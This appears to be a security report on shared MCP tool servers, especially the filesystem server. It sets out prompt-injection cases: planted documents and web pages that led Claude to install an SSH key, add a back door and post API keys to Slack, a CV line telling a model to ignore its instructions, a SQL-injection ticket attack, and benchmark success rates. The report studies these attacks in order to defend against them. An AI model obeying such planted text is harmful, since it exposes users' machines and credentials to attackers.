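# The security of tool servers that many AI agents share, such as a filesystem server

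## How AI applications share a tool server, and why attackers want to reach it

A language model produces text, so it needs another program to read files, query databases or commit code. In many AI applications that program is a tool server, which offers a set of named operations, called tools, and carries them out on request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, defines the format of the requests, so a tool server written once works with any application that follows the standard. The application, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, is called the host application. A model that keeps calling tools until it has finished a task is called an agent.

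The standard spread quickly, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the current version. The official Model Context Protocol repository holds seven reference servers, which its maintainers publish as examples but many people install as they are. One of them, the filesystem server, has tools that read, write, search and edit files. The official set-up tutorial for newcomers uses this server, and many of the problems that tool servers can have occur in it.

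### One request, from the user to the file

Suppose a user wants Claude Desktop to summarise the reports in a folder. The user first adds an entry to the application's configuration file. This one follows the pattern in the Model Context Protocol tutorial:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
               "/Users/alex/reports"]
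    }
  }
}
```

The command `npx` downloads and runs packages written for Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript programs. The `-y` option lets it install the package named next without asking for confirmation. The last line gives the server's allowed directories, the only folders it should access. The entry doesn't specify a version of the package.

From then on, Claude Desktop starts the filesystem server every time it launches. The application creates a component, the MCP client, to hold the connection to that one server, and sends the request `tools/list`. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments the tool accepts. The application then merges the tools of all its servers into one list for the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains.

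The model receives the user's question together with that list. It has no direct access to the disk, so it writes a structured request, here for `list_directory` with the path of the reports folder, and the application controls what happens next. The application may show an approval prompt, which holds the call until the user allows or refuses it. If the call goes ahead, the application sends `tools/call` to the server, which checks the path against the allowed directories, reads the folder and returns the file names. The application adds the names to the model's input, and the model writes its next request, perhaps for `read_multiple_files`.

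The loop can run for a long time and draw on several servers. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent documenting source code. It reads the code through the filesystem server, looks up an outside library through a second server that fetches web pages, and writes a README file through the filesystem server. Text from the user, local files and the web all ends up in the same context, and each new tool call depends on all of it.

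How much of this the user sees depends on the application. In the tutorial, Claude Desktop asks the user before every file operation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so an application that never asks can still follow the protocol. A server can also respond to a call by asking the user a question, such as whether to go ahead with a deletion, and the application then repeats the call with the user's answer.

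### Local and remote servers

The filesystem server in this example is a local server. Claude Desktop starts it as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels between a program and the one that launched it. Such a server typically has a single client. If the user also sets it up in a code editor, the editor starts a second copy.

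A remote server runs elsewhere and takes requests over the network, typically from many clients at once. The official example is the server that Sentry, an error-tracking service, runs on its own platform. Because strangers can reach a remote server, it needs to check who is making a request. The protocol recommends using OAuth, the system behind most "sign in with" buttons, to issue the access tokens.

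A remote server can expose whatever its operator has connected to it. A local server normally runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, and the tutorial warns that the filesystem server can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The operating system would let it open the user's private keys or browser profile. Only the server's own path check keeps it inside the allowed directories, and that check has had flaws.

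A local server may also listen on a network port, which may let other programs on the user's machine call it. A web page may also be able to call it through DNS rebinding, in which an attacker makes a website's name point to the visitor's own computer so that a script in the page can talk to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that local servers communicate through standard input and output, or else require a token or use a restricted channel.

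### What "shared" can mean

A tool server can be shared in three senses, which this report calls shared code, shared access and shared data. A failure spreads differently in each.

Shared code means that many machines run the same program, so a mistake in it exists in every copy. An attacker who works out one exploit can reuse it, but must still reach each machine separately. Different servers also share libraries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,060 servers and found that those written in Java overwhelmingly rely on the Spring framework, so one flaw in Spring could affect many independently written servers. Each machine also has to be updated separately. A user of the entry above gets a corrected filesystem server only once `npx` fetches the new release.

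With shared access, several callers (the agents, applications or scripts that send tool calls) use the same running server or the same stored login. One caller can then obtain what another was entitled to. *Security Best Practices* describes a tool server that connects many applications to an outside service and uses one fixed identity with that service. The user approves one application, and the service records the consent in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a second application with the tool server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie, recognises the fixed identity and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives access in the user's name. The tool server can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each application.

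A simpler version of the same failure involves handles, the reference numbers that servers issue for things like a shopping basket or an open workflow. If a server does not check who owns a handle, anyone who learns the number can work on another user's data. The server also cannot rely on the application name that normally accompanies a request, because the protocol provides that name for debugging and the application can leave it out.

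Two agents can share data without sharing a server process or a login, for example by reading and writing the same files through separate copies of the filesystem server. Suppose one agent saves an extract from a web page in a project folder, and a week later a second agent, which has permission to send email, reads the extract as background. Any instruction hidden in the extract then reaches the second agent, even though that agent never visited the page. Updating the server doesn't remove the instruction, because it is stored in the file.

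One installation can easily combine all three kinds of sharing, but different measures limit the damage from each. A patch helps with shared code, separate identities and permissions help with shared access, and shared data calls for some control over which agents read what other agents have written.

### What "connected by default" can mean

MCP itself connects no server to anything. When a file server is nonetheless present "by default", the choice came from one of three places.

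The maker of an AI application may also supply its file tools. Docker's *Filesystem Tool*, for example, describes file operations that Docker provides for its own agents, with relative paths starting from the directory where the session began. In such a product, the vendor's defaults for which files the tools can reach apply to every customer who doesn't change them.

More often, a user has copied a standard example. The tutorial and the repository both print configuration entries ready to paste. The tutorial's entry grants access to the desktop and the downloads folder. Browsers save files from strangers in the downloads folder, so a reader who changes only the username gives the model a steady supply of outside text, along with tools for altering files in the same place. The tutorial does advise granting access only to folders that the user is comfortable having the model read and modify.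 The repository goes further and warns that its servers are educational examples and not production-ready, but neither warning is included in the entry a user pastes.

Finally, conversations at different times can share a server. A user configures it once, for one job, and it starts every time the application launches. Months later, when the user asks about something unrelated to files, the server's tools are still on the model's list, and an attack in that conversation can use them.

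### Prompt injection

Prompt injection lets an attacker use these tools without breaking into anything. The attacker plants text in material that a model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives a harmless example in which a company uses a model to screen job applications. A candidate adds a line to a CV, hidden from human readers, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may obey the line instead of reading it as part of the document.

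Suppose that the screening application reads its CVs through the filesystem server. The server receives a legitimate request for a file in an allowed directory and returns the contents unchanged. The problem arises afterwards, when the model processes the text, and the consequences depend on which tools are connected. The worst outcome is a bad recommendation if the model has no tools, but if it can call `write_file`, a planted line could ask it to change the other candidates' files. Bühler and colleagues note that planted instructions can also appear in the tool descriptions that servers supply, which the model reads as well.

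Developers have tried to detect planted text, to train models to prioritise genuine instructions over it, and to mark for the model which passages are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one. The NCSC recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase that derives from an accident involving a compiler.

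### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

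The compiler had the right to overwrite that file even though the user didn't. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to misuse authority it legitimately holds.

This happens under ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro define in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix function `open()`. A program passes it a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under.

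The filesystem server fits both descriptions. It receives a path, which is only a name, and opens the file with the permissions of the user's account. Nothing in the path shows whether it came from the user's question or from a sentence in a downloaded document. The operating system allows the access because the process belongs to the user, and the server allows it because the path is inside the allowed directories. Logins can be ambient as well. Desktop extensions are installable local servers, and Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* presents their use of the user's existing single sign-on and browser sessions as a convenience.

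The comparison with Hardy's compiler is close but not exact. The doubt in that case is about whose authority applies, but *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that for an agent it is about what the user meant, because the agent cannot reliably separate a request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the decision is probabilistic and that the chain of authority may run through several agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the matter to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm who called it, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email caused the call.

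Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using. A programmer could label each use because separate parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output. A model has no such separate parts to label. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it, so that the compiler could write debugging output only to a file the user had the right to hand over. Capabilities would limit which files an agent could reach, but planted text could still cause the agent to misuse the files the user did hand over.

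This is why so much of the advice concerns limiting damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing the risk and impact of injection instead of hoping for a complete fix, and keeping models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The oldest rule for limiting impact is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. Miller and colleagues point out that, under this rule, access should cover as few resources as possible and go to as few programs as possible.

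The configuration entry for the filesystem server limits which folders the server can access, but not which operations it offers. AgentSUMO's *Filesystem MCP Server*, the documentation of a project that uses the server, lists thirteen tools. According to a copy of the server's manual on the site crypto-deploy, nine of them are read-only, while `write_file` overwrites existing files. An agent that only needs to summarise reports receives all thirteen unless the application filters the list.

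### Whether reuse makes a server a better target

The filesystem server is likely to attract attackers for three reasons. Its code and tool names are public, so an attacker can install a copy and test attacks on it. It runs with the permissions of the user's account. And because many people have it, an attacker can try the same attack in many places, with a fair chance that the server is installed and perhaps set up with the tutorial's example folders.

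Known tool names help an attacker exploit a bug in the server's code. They matter less for prompt injection because, as *Silent Egress* notes, the attacker can describe the desired effect in ordinary language and leave the model to find the right tool and fill in its arguments. The half a billion monthly downloads are poor evidence of how many people run any one server, because they are downloads of general MCP libraries and download counts usually include automated builds.

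However, a popular server also attracts people who look for faults in order to fix them. Beber, who wrote the analysis *EscapeRoute* for the security company Cymulate, reported two flaws in the filesystem server to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic released a patch on 1 July, and Beber saw many users adopt it soon afterwards, though he gives no figure. Three months is not fast for flaws that severe, but a patch for an obscure server might have taken much longer or never come. Guo and colleagues found that 21.9% of the servers they examined had received no update for more than a year.

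Even popular servers may not be maintained. The official repository lists thirteen former reference servers as archived, including those for GitHub and PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The same page still has ready-to-copy configuration entries for both.

I find the counter-argument persuasive for shared code, where there is a bug to find and a patch to send out.

It is much weaker against prompt injection, where the server may have worked exactly as designed, and against text planted in shared files, which remains after every machine has installed the latest version.

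## How widely the same servers are reused, and what applications let them do

An attacker gains little from studying the filesystem server unless many people run it. The best public evidence of how many do is its download count on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The package's index entry on ecosyste.ms, *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem*, showed 537,825 downloads a month in late January, 746,993 in February and 1,768,585 in the month to 3 April 2026. By June, the page of the same name on DepScope, which rates packages, showed 302,833 downloads a week, or about 1.3 million a month.

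The number of users is unlikely to have tripled in about two months and then dropped, so automated installs probably explain part of the swing. The `npx` command downloads a package again on each fresh machine, so a company that tests its software on a new virtual machine every time can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. On a laptop, `npx` can reuse a stored copy, so someone who runs the server every day may add nothing to the count.

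*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 tools, lists further gaps in download counts. The counts leave out remote servers, private copies of the registry and the ready-made connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot. They may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Stein therefore uses them to compare servers and follow trends, and draws no conclusions about how often agents call a tool.

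By these counts, the filesystem server is popular but far from universal. The servers that Stein could match to download records were downloaded about 14 million times in February 2026. The filesystem server's 747,000 downloads would be roughly 5% of that, although the two figures come from separate counts. Servers published by companies such as PayPal, Stripe, Google and GitHub made up 45 million of the 78 million downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The entries that GitHub shows first in its registry of 790 servers also come from companies. One is Microsoft's Playwright, which controls a web browser.

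According to the Model Context Protocol repository, Brave's own server has replaced the reference server for its search engine, and a company called Zencoder now maintains the one for Slack. The repository's 74,730 stars, a kind of public bookmark on GitHub, are for the whole collection, so we can't tell from them which server people wanted.

### Applications that bring their own file tools

Few application makers ship the filesystem server inside their products, which would give it to users who hadn't chosen it. The Desktop Insights page *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem* reports the package in 21 of 24,465 applications. The company, which inspects the contents of desktop software, counts Mac and Windows versions separately, and the 20 entries it names represent about 15 products. Claude Desktop is not among them. Most of the server's users have presumably pasted the tutorial's entry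 into a configuration file instead, and this method misses them because `npx` fetches the package later.

Several large vendors, including Docker, have built file access into their products instead. Coding agents such as Claude Code come with tools for reading and editing files. Calendar access developed similarly, according to Stein. A developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic then added ready-made calendar tools to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025.

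Someone who uses a product with built-in file tools has less reason to install the filesystem server, and a bug in that server's path check would not affect the built-in tools. Text planted in a file would still work as before, because the model still reads the file. Each vendor also has to write and maintain its own path check, and a closed product's check may be harder for outsiders to examine than the filesystem server's public code.

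### What 1,723 applications allow

What a model can do with a connected server depends on the host application. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source host applications on GitHub. They drew these from 6,994 candidates, which remained after they discarded tiny projects and those with fewer than 10 stars. To find projects, they ran 46 searches, some for phrases such as "MCP Client" and others for code that opens a connection to a server.

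Many of these were tool servers, software libraries or plain documentation. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each project's description and most relevant files and asked it to sort the projects. On 68 projects they had labelled by hand, the model found 19 of the 21 host applications and did not misclassify any other project as one. They then read 50 applications closely to decide which features to record, and used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to look for the same features in the rest. In a later check of 30 applications, GPT-5 mini's answers matched the researchers' own 96.5% of the time, excluding cases it had marked as unsure.

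The study covers three controls. Logging records what happened and stops nothing, and 90.8% of the applications have it. An on/off list, which 77.2% have, lets the user enable or disable servers or single tools in advance. After that, an enabled tool runs without further questions. Only 37.2% have an approval prompt. The applications combine these controls as follows:

| Controls in the application | Share of applications |
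|---|---|
| On/off list, approval prompt and logging | 32.3% |
| On/off list and logging, no approval prompt | 40.0% |
| Logging only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| Other combinations | about 8% |

The logging-only group and the group with no controls together make up the 20.0% in which a model can call any tool on any connected server.

Two chat programs from the study differ in whether they ask the user before making a tool call. NextChat logs the call and passes it straight to the server, while ChatMCP opens a dialog that closes only when the user allows or cancels the call. A filesystem server connected to both receives the same kind of request from each, and nothing in the request shows whether a person approved it. Unless the operating system asks for permission itself, as Windows does for some agents, a NextChat user is not asked to approve the call.

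These percentages count every application equally, whether it has 10 stars or a million users. They are also based on what the code contains, so 5ire still counts among the 37.2% even though its users can answer "always" to an approval prompt, after which the tool runs without asking. Of the applications, 21.6% are tools for developers who build or test AI systems, where a missing prompt may do little harm. The study leaves out closed products such as Claude Desktop, which asks before every file operation in the official tutorial. Even so, an on/off list is a weak defence against prompt injection, because the filesystem server will usually be switched on in the conversation where the planted text appears.

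### How tool servers differ from ordinary dependencies

Programmers have long relied on other people's packages, called dependencies, and have built ways to track them. A JavaScript project lists its dependencies in a file always named `package.json`. A scanner can compare that list with a database of known flaws and warn the developer before the program runs.

Host applications keep similar lists, but in no standard place. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% list their servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, `mcp.json`. The other 14.8% use only a database, which may be inside the user's browser. As a result, ecosyste.ms listed no packages or code repositories that depended on the filesystem server in April 2026, when the server had nearly 1.8 million downloads a month.

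The filesystem server is an npm package, and GitHub's advisory database has entries for both flaws that Beber reported. Majeed and colleagues' further claim that no vulnerability database exists for tool servers is therefore too strong, at least for this server. However, nothing links the advisories to the people affected, since a scanner that looks for `package.json` will not find a server named in a chat program's settings.

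A package manager can hold a project to an exact version, but the standard configuration entries for tool servers leave the version open. A user who copies such an entry may receive a security fix automatically, but would receive a malicious release in the same way. It is unknown how many users specify an exact version. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of 9,200 server declarations from public projects, lists this as a question for future research.

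The more basic difference is who decides to use the code. A programmer writes each call to an ordinary library, so a reviewer can find every call before the program runs. With a tool server, the model writes the calls during the conversation, so a reviewer can see which tools are available but not which ones the model will use. The last chance to stop a bad call is therefore when the model makes it, and 62.8% of the applications in the study have no approval prompt at that point.

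### One connection or several

Some attacks only work in an application that connects to two servers, for instance one that brings in a stranger's text and another that writes to the disk. In the 2025 crawl by Guo and colleagues, 276 of 341 client applications (80.9%) supported only one server connection, and the other 65 supported several. If that is right, most applications at the time could not have connected to a handful of standard servers at once.

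Guo and colleagues collected listings from six online directories between 26 July and 12 September 2025. They discarded more than half of the server listings as placeholders, inactive copies or abandoned projects, but only 22 of the 363 client listings. Such filtering greatly affects the server count. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 52,539 servers for directories that mostly link to code on GitHub, more than six times the 8,060 that Guo and colleagues kept.

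The 80.9% figure may be unreliable. Some listings may use "client" in the protocol's sense, for the component that holds a single connection, rather than for the whole application. The paper also describes the remaining 19% inconsistently, in one passage as clients that support several connections and in another as clients that interact with more than one listed server. It also gives conflicting figures for how many clients connect locally through standard input and output, 38.1% in one place and 339 of the 341 in another.

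Majeed and colleagues finished their search on 11 June 2026, about nine months after the crawl ended. They looked for code instead of directory listings and included only projects with at least 10 stars. They did not count connections, but the configuration files they describe hold lists of servers. Also, 59.5% of their applications are general-purpose, typically chat programs to which users add the servers they want. Support for several servers was therefore probably normal among the more established projects by 2026. Claude Desktop, which has far more users than a typical directory entry, can manage several connections at once.

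A great many people download the filesystem server, but few applications include it, and most users have to add it themselves. The idea that many applications connect to the same few servers by default is therefore only partly right. Neither study shows which servers people install together. The declarations in *MCP-Eco* could show this for public projects, but not for the private settings on people's laptops.

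### The dispute over command execution

Many applications also share the official software kits for connecting to servers. In the study by Majeed and colleagues, 81.1% of the applications use one. When a configuration entry names a local server, the kit runs the command in that entry, such as the `npx` line in the filesystem example.

In April 2026 researchers at OX Security argued that this behaviour is a vulnerability. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they found it in GPT Researcher, an agent whose users could add a tool server by supplying the command to start it. The machine running the service executed any command a user supplied, even when no tool server started and the user saw an error message. The researchers first suspected LangChain, a library for building agents, then traced the cause to the original MCP code.

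OX Security estimated the reach at potentially millions of agents and 200,000 servers. Its researchers said they had run commands on six live services of companies with paying customers. They had also sent more than 30 reports to affected projects, which led to 10 published vulnerabilities rated high or critical.

OX Security's figure of 200,000 is hard to test. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, of more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. Many remote servers at such addresses do not check who is calling, which is a separate weakness. The Censys count does not set an upper limit on OX Security's figure, because a web service can start tool servers internally without exposing them. The six live services are better evidence than either total, because the researchers ran commands on them.

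Anthropic and LangChain both replied that the behaviour was expected. Anthropic said it was not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with servers started this way, and said that developers were responsible for securing the code. OX Security answered that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix a danger in a kit they trust.

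Anthropic's reply works for someone editing a configuration file on their own laptop. That person could type the same command into a terminal, so the kit gives them no new power. The permission in question is for changing the file, separate from the approval prompts that Majeed and colleagues counted. The reply works much less well for a hosted service, where the command may come from a hostile customer but the machine and its data belong to the company, so the customer's permission protects nobody.

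The service can best prevent this, because it can distinguish customers' input from other input. It can refuse customers' commands, accept only a fixed list of servers, or start each server in a sandbox that holds none of the company's data. The kit cannot identify who typed a command, but it could still reject unfamiliar commands unless a developer deliberately allows them, although this would break some set-ups that work today. OX Security has the better argument here, since one safer default in the kit would protect many developers who never read the security policy.

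## Planted text that makes an agent misuse a file or database server

If ordinary text can lead a model to make a harmful call, an attacker does not need to supply a command or find a flaw in the filesystem server. *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) demonstrated this less than half a year after MCP appeared. The two researchers, from the technology contractor Leidos, connected standard tool servers to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, then tried to make the models plant malicious code on the user's machine, open the machine to remote access and steal credentials.

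### Requests typed straight into the chat

In one test, the user asked Claude to add a line to the shell's start-up file, whose commands run whenever the user opens a terminal. The line would have opened a back door to the machine, but the researchers had disguised it as numeric character codes. Claude decoded it, recognised the back door and refused. The researchers then made a similar request with the command in plain text. Claude said the command could expose the system, but still used the filesystem server to find the file, read it and add the line.

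Claude had explained the danger in both conversations, so it knew enough to refuse. Its other answers were just as hard to predict. It turned down another plain-text back door even after the user claimed that refusing would cost him a million dollars. When a user told it to install a login key and not to argue, it wrote the key and then offered security advice.

Llama carried out requests of all three kinds. It refused only when the wording contained an openly hostile term such as "hack" or "steal", which a real attacker has no reason to include, and it complied once the term was removed.

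Radosevich and Halloran show single conversations, and the commands changed along with the wording. Chance may explain part of the difference, since a chat model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers also concede that direct requests pose little threat, because the attacker has to be at the user's keyboard. Someone with that access could usually edit the file by hand. The tests are still good evidence for the researchers' main advice, which is not to rely on a model's refusals as the only barrier.

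### A document that installed a login key

Radosevich and Halloran reached the model from a distance by writing a short text file about MCP. It praised the filesystem server as a handy tool that automatically creates the file listing the keys that SSH, the standard remote login program, accepts for the user's account. The text also supplied a key to put in that file. In a real attack, the attacker would publish such a document and wait for people to download it.

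In the demonstration, the user had Claude load the document into Chroma, a vector database, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words. The user then asked Claude to search the database for information about MCP and perform any actions it found. Claude queried Chroma, received the planted passage and created the key file through the filesystem server. The holder of the matching private key could then log in to the machine if it accepted remote logins.

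Another document described the filesystem server as a tool that automatically sends certain secret keys over Slack. Claude took this for a security monitoring feature. It used Everything, a reference server meant for testing, to read the settings that held the keys, then posted the user's OpenAI and Hugging Face keys to Slack.

Every server worked as designed in these attacks. What the attacker and the victim shared was data, in the form of a public document.

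The demonstrations are less alarming than they seem because the user had told Claude to act on whatever the search returned, and Claude gave that instruction as its reason for going ahead. If the user had asked only for a summary, Claude might not have done anything more. The researchers report no success rates, so it is unclear how many attempts they needed. Claude Desktop normally asks for approval before a file operation, so somebody presumably approved the write.

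The set-up also made the attack easier. The configuration file printed in the audit gives the filesystem server access to the user's entire home folder, which holds the shell's start-up file and the SSH keys. If the researchers had used the tutorial's entry, which includes only the desktop and the downloads folder, the server's path check should have refused both writes. The stolen API keys were in the configuration of the Everything server, which few people outside software development have reason to install. The audit describes that server and the filesystem server as packaged with Claude Desktop, but the audit's configuration file uses `npx` to download both.

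Radosevich and Halloran also released a scanner, McpSafetyScanner, in which language-model agents read a user's server configuration, look for ways to abuse the tools and search for remedies. In under a minute it found the attack routes the researchers had used, and it sensibly recommended restricting the directories the writing tools could operate in. However, the researchers tried it on servers they had already attacked and did not count false alarms. It also examines servers, not the documents that pass through them, so it would not find the planted text.

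### From a web page, and with models trained to refuse

Careful users had some protection when the attack required a download. Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, removed that requirement by putting the planted text at the bottom of a web page with a recipe. A user asked Claude to save the page in Chroma, and Claude fetched it with Puppeteer, a server that controls a web browser. When the user later searched the database for "MCP", Claude found the text and used the filesystem server to give the attacker access to the machine. In one of the two demonstrations, Claude recognised that the instructions were malicious but still followed them.

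Halloran then tested whether training could make models refuse. He started with about 34,000 public records of software flaws and had a language model turn each attack into a series of Linux commands. Next, a model picked out the 1,150 attacks that needed only the filesystem server's tools and rewrote each as a friendly request with no threatening words. He kept 115 for testing and used the rest, together with harmless requests, for training.

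The test covered eight versions of small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received every request ten times. Halloran counted a strict refusal only if the model refused all ten times, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Before any training, the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, strictly refused 23.8% of the requests.

Halloran tried two remedies. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the best score to only about 34%. The other remedy needs no training and instead adds similar examples of harmful and harmless requests to the model's input each time. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.4% with this second remedy and 79.8% with both, and the models still accepted nearly all the harmless requests. Most models did far worse than Llama, and the average with both remedies was 24.1%. Halloran describes preference training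 as an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the averages he gives of 8.5% before it and 6.7% after.

With both remedies, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97% of individual attempts, but under the strict count, which requires the model to refuse a request all ten times, it refused only 79.8% of requests. If every attempt carried the same independent 3% risk, the model would refuse all ten with a probability of 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The measured figure is slightly better, probably because the failures were concentrated in certain requests. An attacker who can plant the same text on many pages, or reach many users with one page, gets repeated attempts without extra effort.

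All these rates are for requests that appear to come from the user, so they don't measure how often a model would obey the same words inside a document. The source matters because many of the requests are not harmful in themselves. One asks the model to search a program's logs for hints about credentials. The machine's owner might have a good reason to ask for that, but a stranger who plants the request in a web page would not. If a model learns to judge such requests by their content alone, it will either refuse the owner or comply with the planted text.

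### How often newer models obey planted text

Later studies have measured how often attacks succeed. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), attacks aimed at misusing file operations succeeded 65% of the time against the audit's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 64% of the time against its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The attackers in that study hid their instructions in tool descriptions, not documents, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often a poisoned file would succeed.

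Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested files directly. They kept the tool servers, the tasks and the surrounding program the same and changed only the model. For each of 25 kinds of attack they wrote five scenarios and ran each scenario three times. One kind hides instructions in files that the model reads. Another puts harmful content into a tool's reply. The results for the seven larger models were as follows:

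| Model | Success of instructions hidden in files | Success of harmful tool replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 100% |

The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, but the table does not reliably show which model is safe. GPT-4.1 ignored every instruction in a file but complied with most of the harmful tool replies. The two cases are similar for a model because a file's contents also arrive as a tool reply, so the details of the scenarios probably account for much of the gap.

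Each figure also comes from only 15 runs, and Birhan and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the runs amount to little more than five separate tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether these attacks had succeeded. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the same runs, the two models disagreed about one run in six. This could shift a score noticeably, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 100%.

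*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used far more runs and found much lower rates. It tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as repairing a program or organising files, with instructions planted in file names, file contents, settings, archives and command output. Across 26,220 runs without added defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 12.6% when a model judged the runs and 19.6% by automatic checks for traces such as altered files. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, at 41.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 3.2%. However, a spending limit cut many of Claude's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its low rate as evidence that it resists the attacks.

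The average may be too low, because human checks of a sample of the runs found that the judging model tended to miss successful attacks. The agents in this study also used a Linux shell, not a filesystem server. To see whether the results carried over to commercial products, the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The attacks worked again in 102 cases, or 22%. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second attempt in the shell too. The researchers did not repeat attacks that had failed the first time, a few of which might have worked in the products.

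A successful attack can be hard to notice because the user may still get what they asked for. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a step the job required and carried it out alongside the real work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

A plain warning against planted instructions, only a few sentences long, reduced the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of attacks that Nguyen and colleagues chose because they often worked. That is a large reduction, but an attacker who knew about the warning could write instructions that get around it. About one in seven attacks also still succeeded, which is far too many for an agent that can write to a home folder.

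These two benchmarks, both from October 2026, do not include that autumn's newest models, but they show that the problem persists in models newer than those in the original audit and that newer models are not necessarily safer. GPT-5's rate in *INFUSE* was 26.3%, three times that of the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

### The reference SQLite server

Planted text can do more harm when the server that stores it has a flaw. The official MCP repository used to include a reference server for SQLite, a database program that keeps a whole database in a single file. The security company Trend Micro found a flaw in that server and described it in *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*.

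Programs give instructions to a database in a language called SQL. If a program joins a stranger's text onto its own instruction, the database cannot distinguish the two, so a stranger who knows SQL can extend the instruction. Programmers call this SQL injection and have known the remedy for well over a decade. The program sends the instruction and the stranger's text separately, and the database treats the text only as data. The SQLite server did not use this remedy, although it could have. The NCSC has pointed out that language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

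Trend Micro illustrated the danger with a hypothetical help desk. Customers submit tickets through a web form, and an agent stores them through the SQLite server. A second agent, which can also send email, handles tickets marked "open". An attacker submits a ticket whose text completes its own record and adds another, already marked "open", that contains an instruction for the second agent. Because the added record is already "open", it bypasses any check the company applies to new tickets awaiting review. The second agent reads the instruction as part of its work and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

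Repairing the flaw would not make this help desk safe, because the agent reads strangers' tickets and can also email customer files. The flaw lets an attacker skip the review and choose how the record is labelled. Without it, an attacker could still put the same instruction in an ordinary ticket, which would reach the agent if it passed review.

People who maintain their own copy of the server may have to change their agents as well as repair the server. According to PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server*, the package's page on the main registry for Python software, the tool `write_query` takes a complete SQL statement as its argument. The model or the application has already mixed the customer's words into that statement before the server receives it. Trend Micro's suggested repair therefore adds a separate place for those words, but this works only if the caller puts them there.

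#### How many copies there are, and whether a fix came

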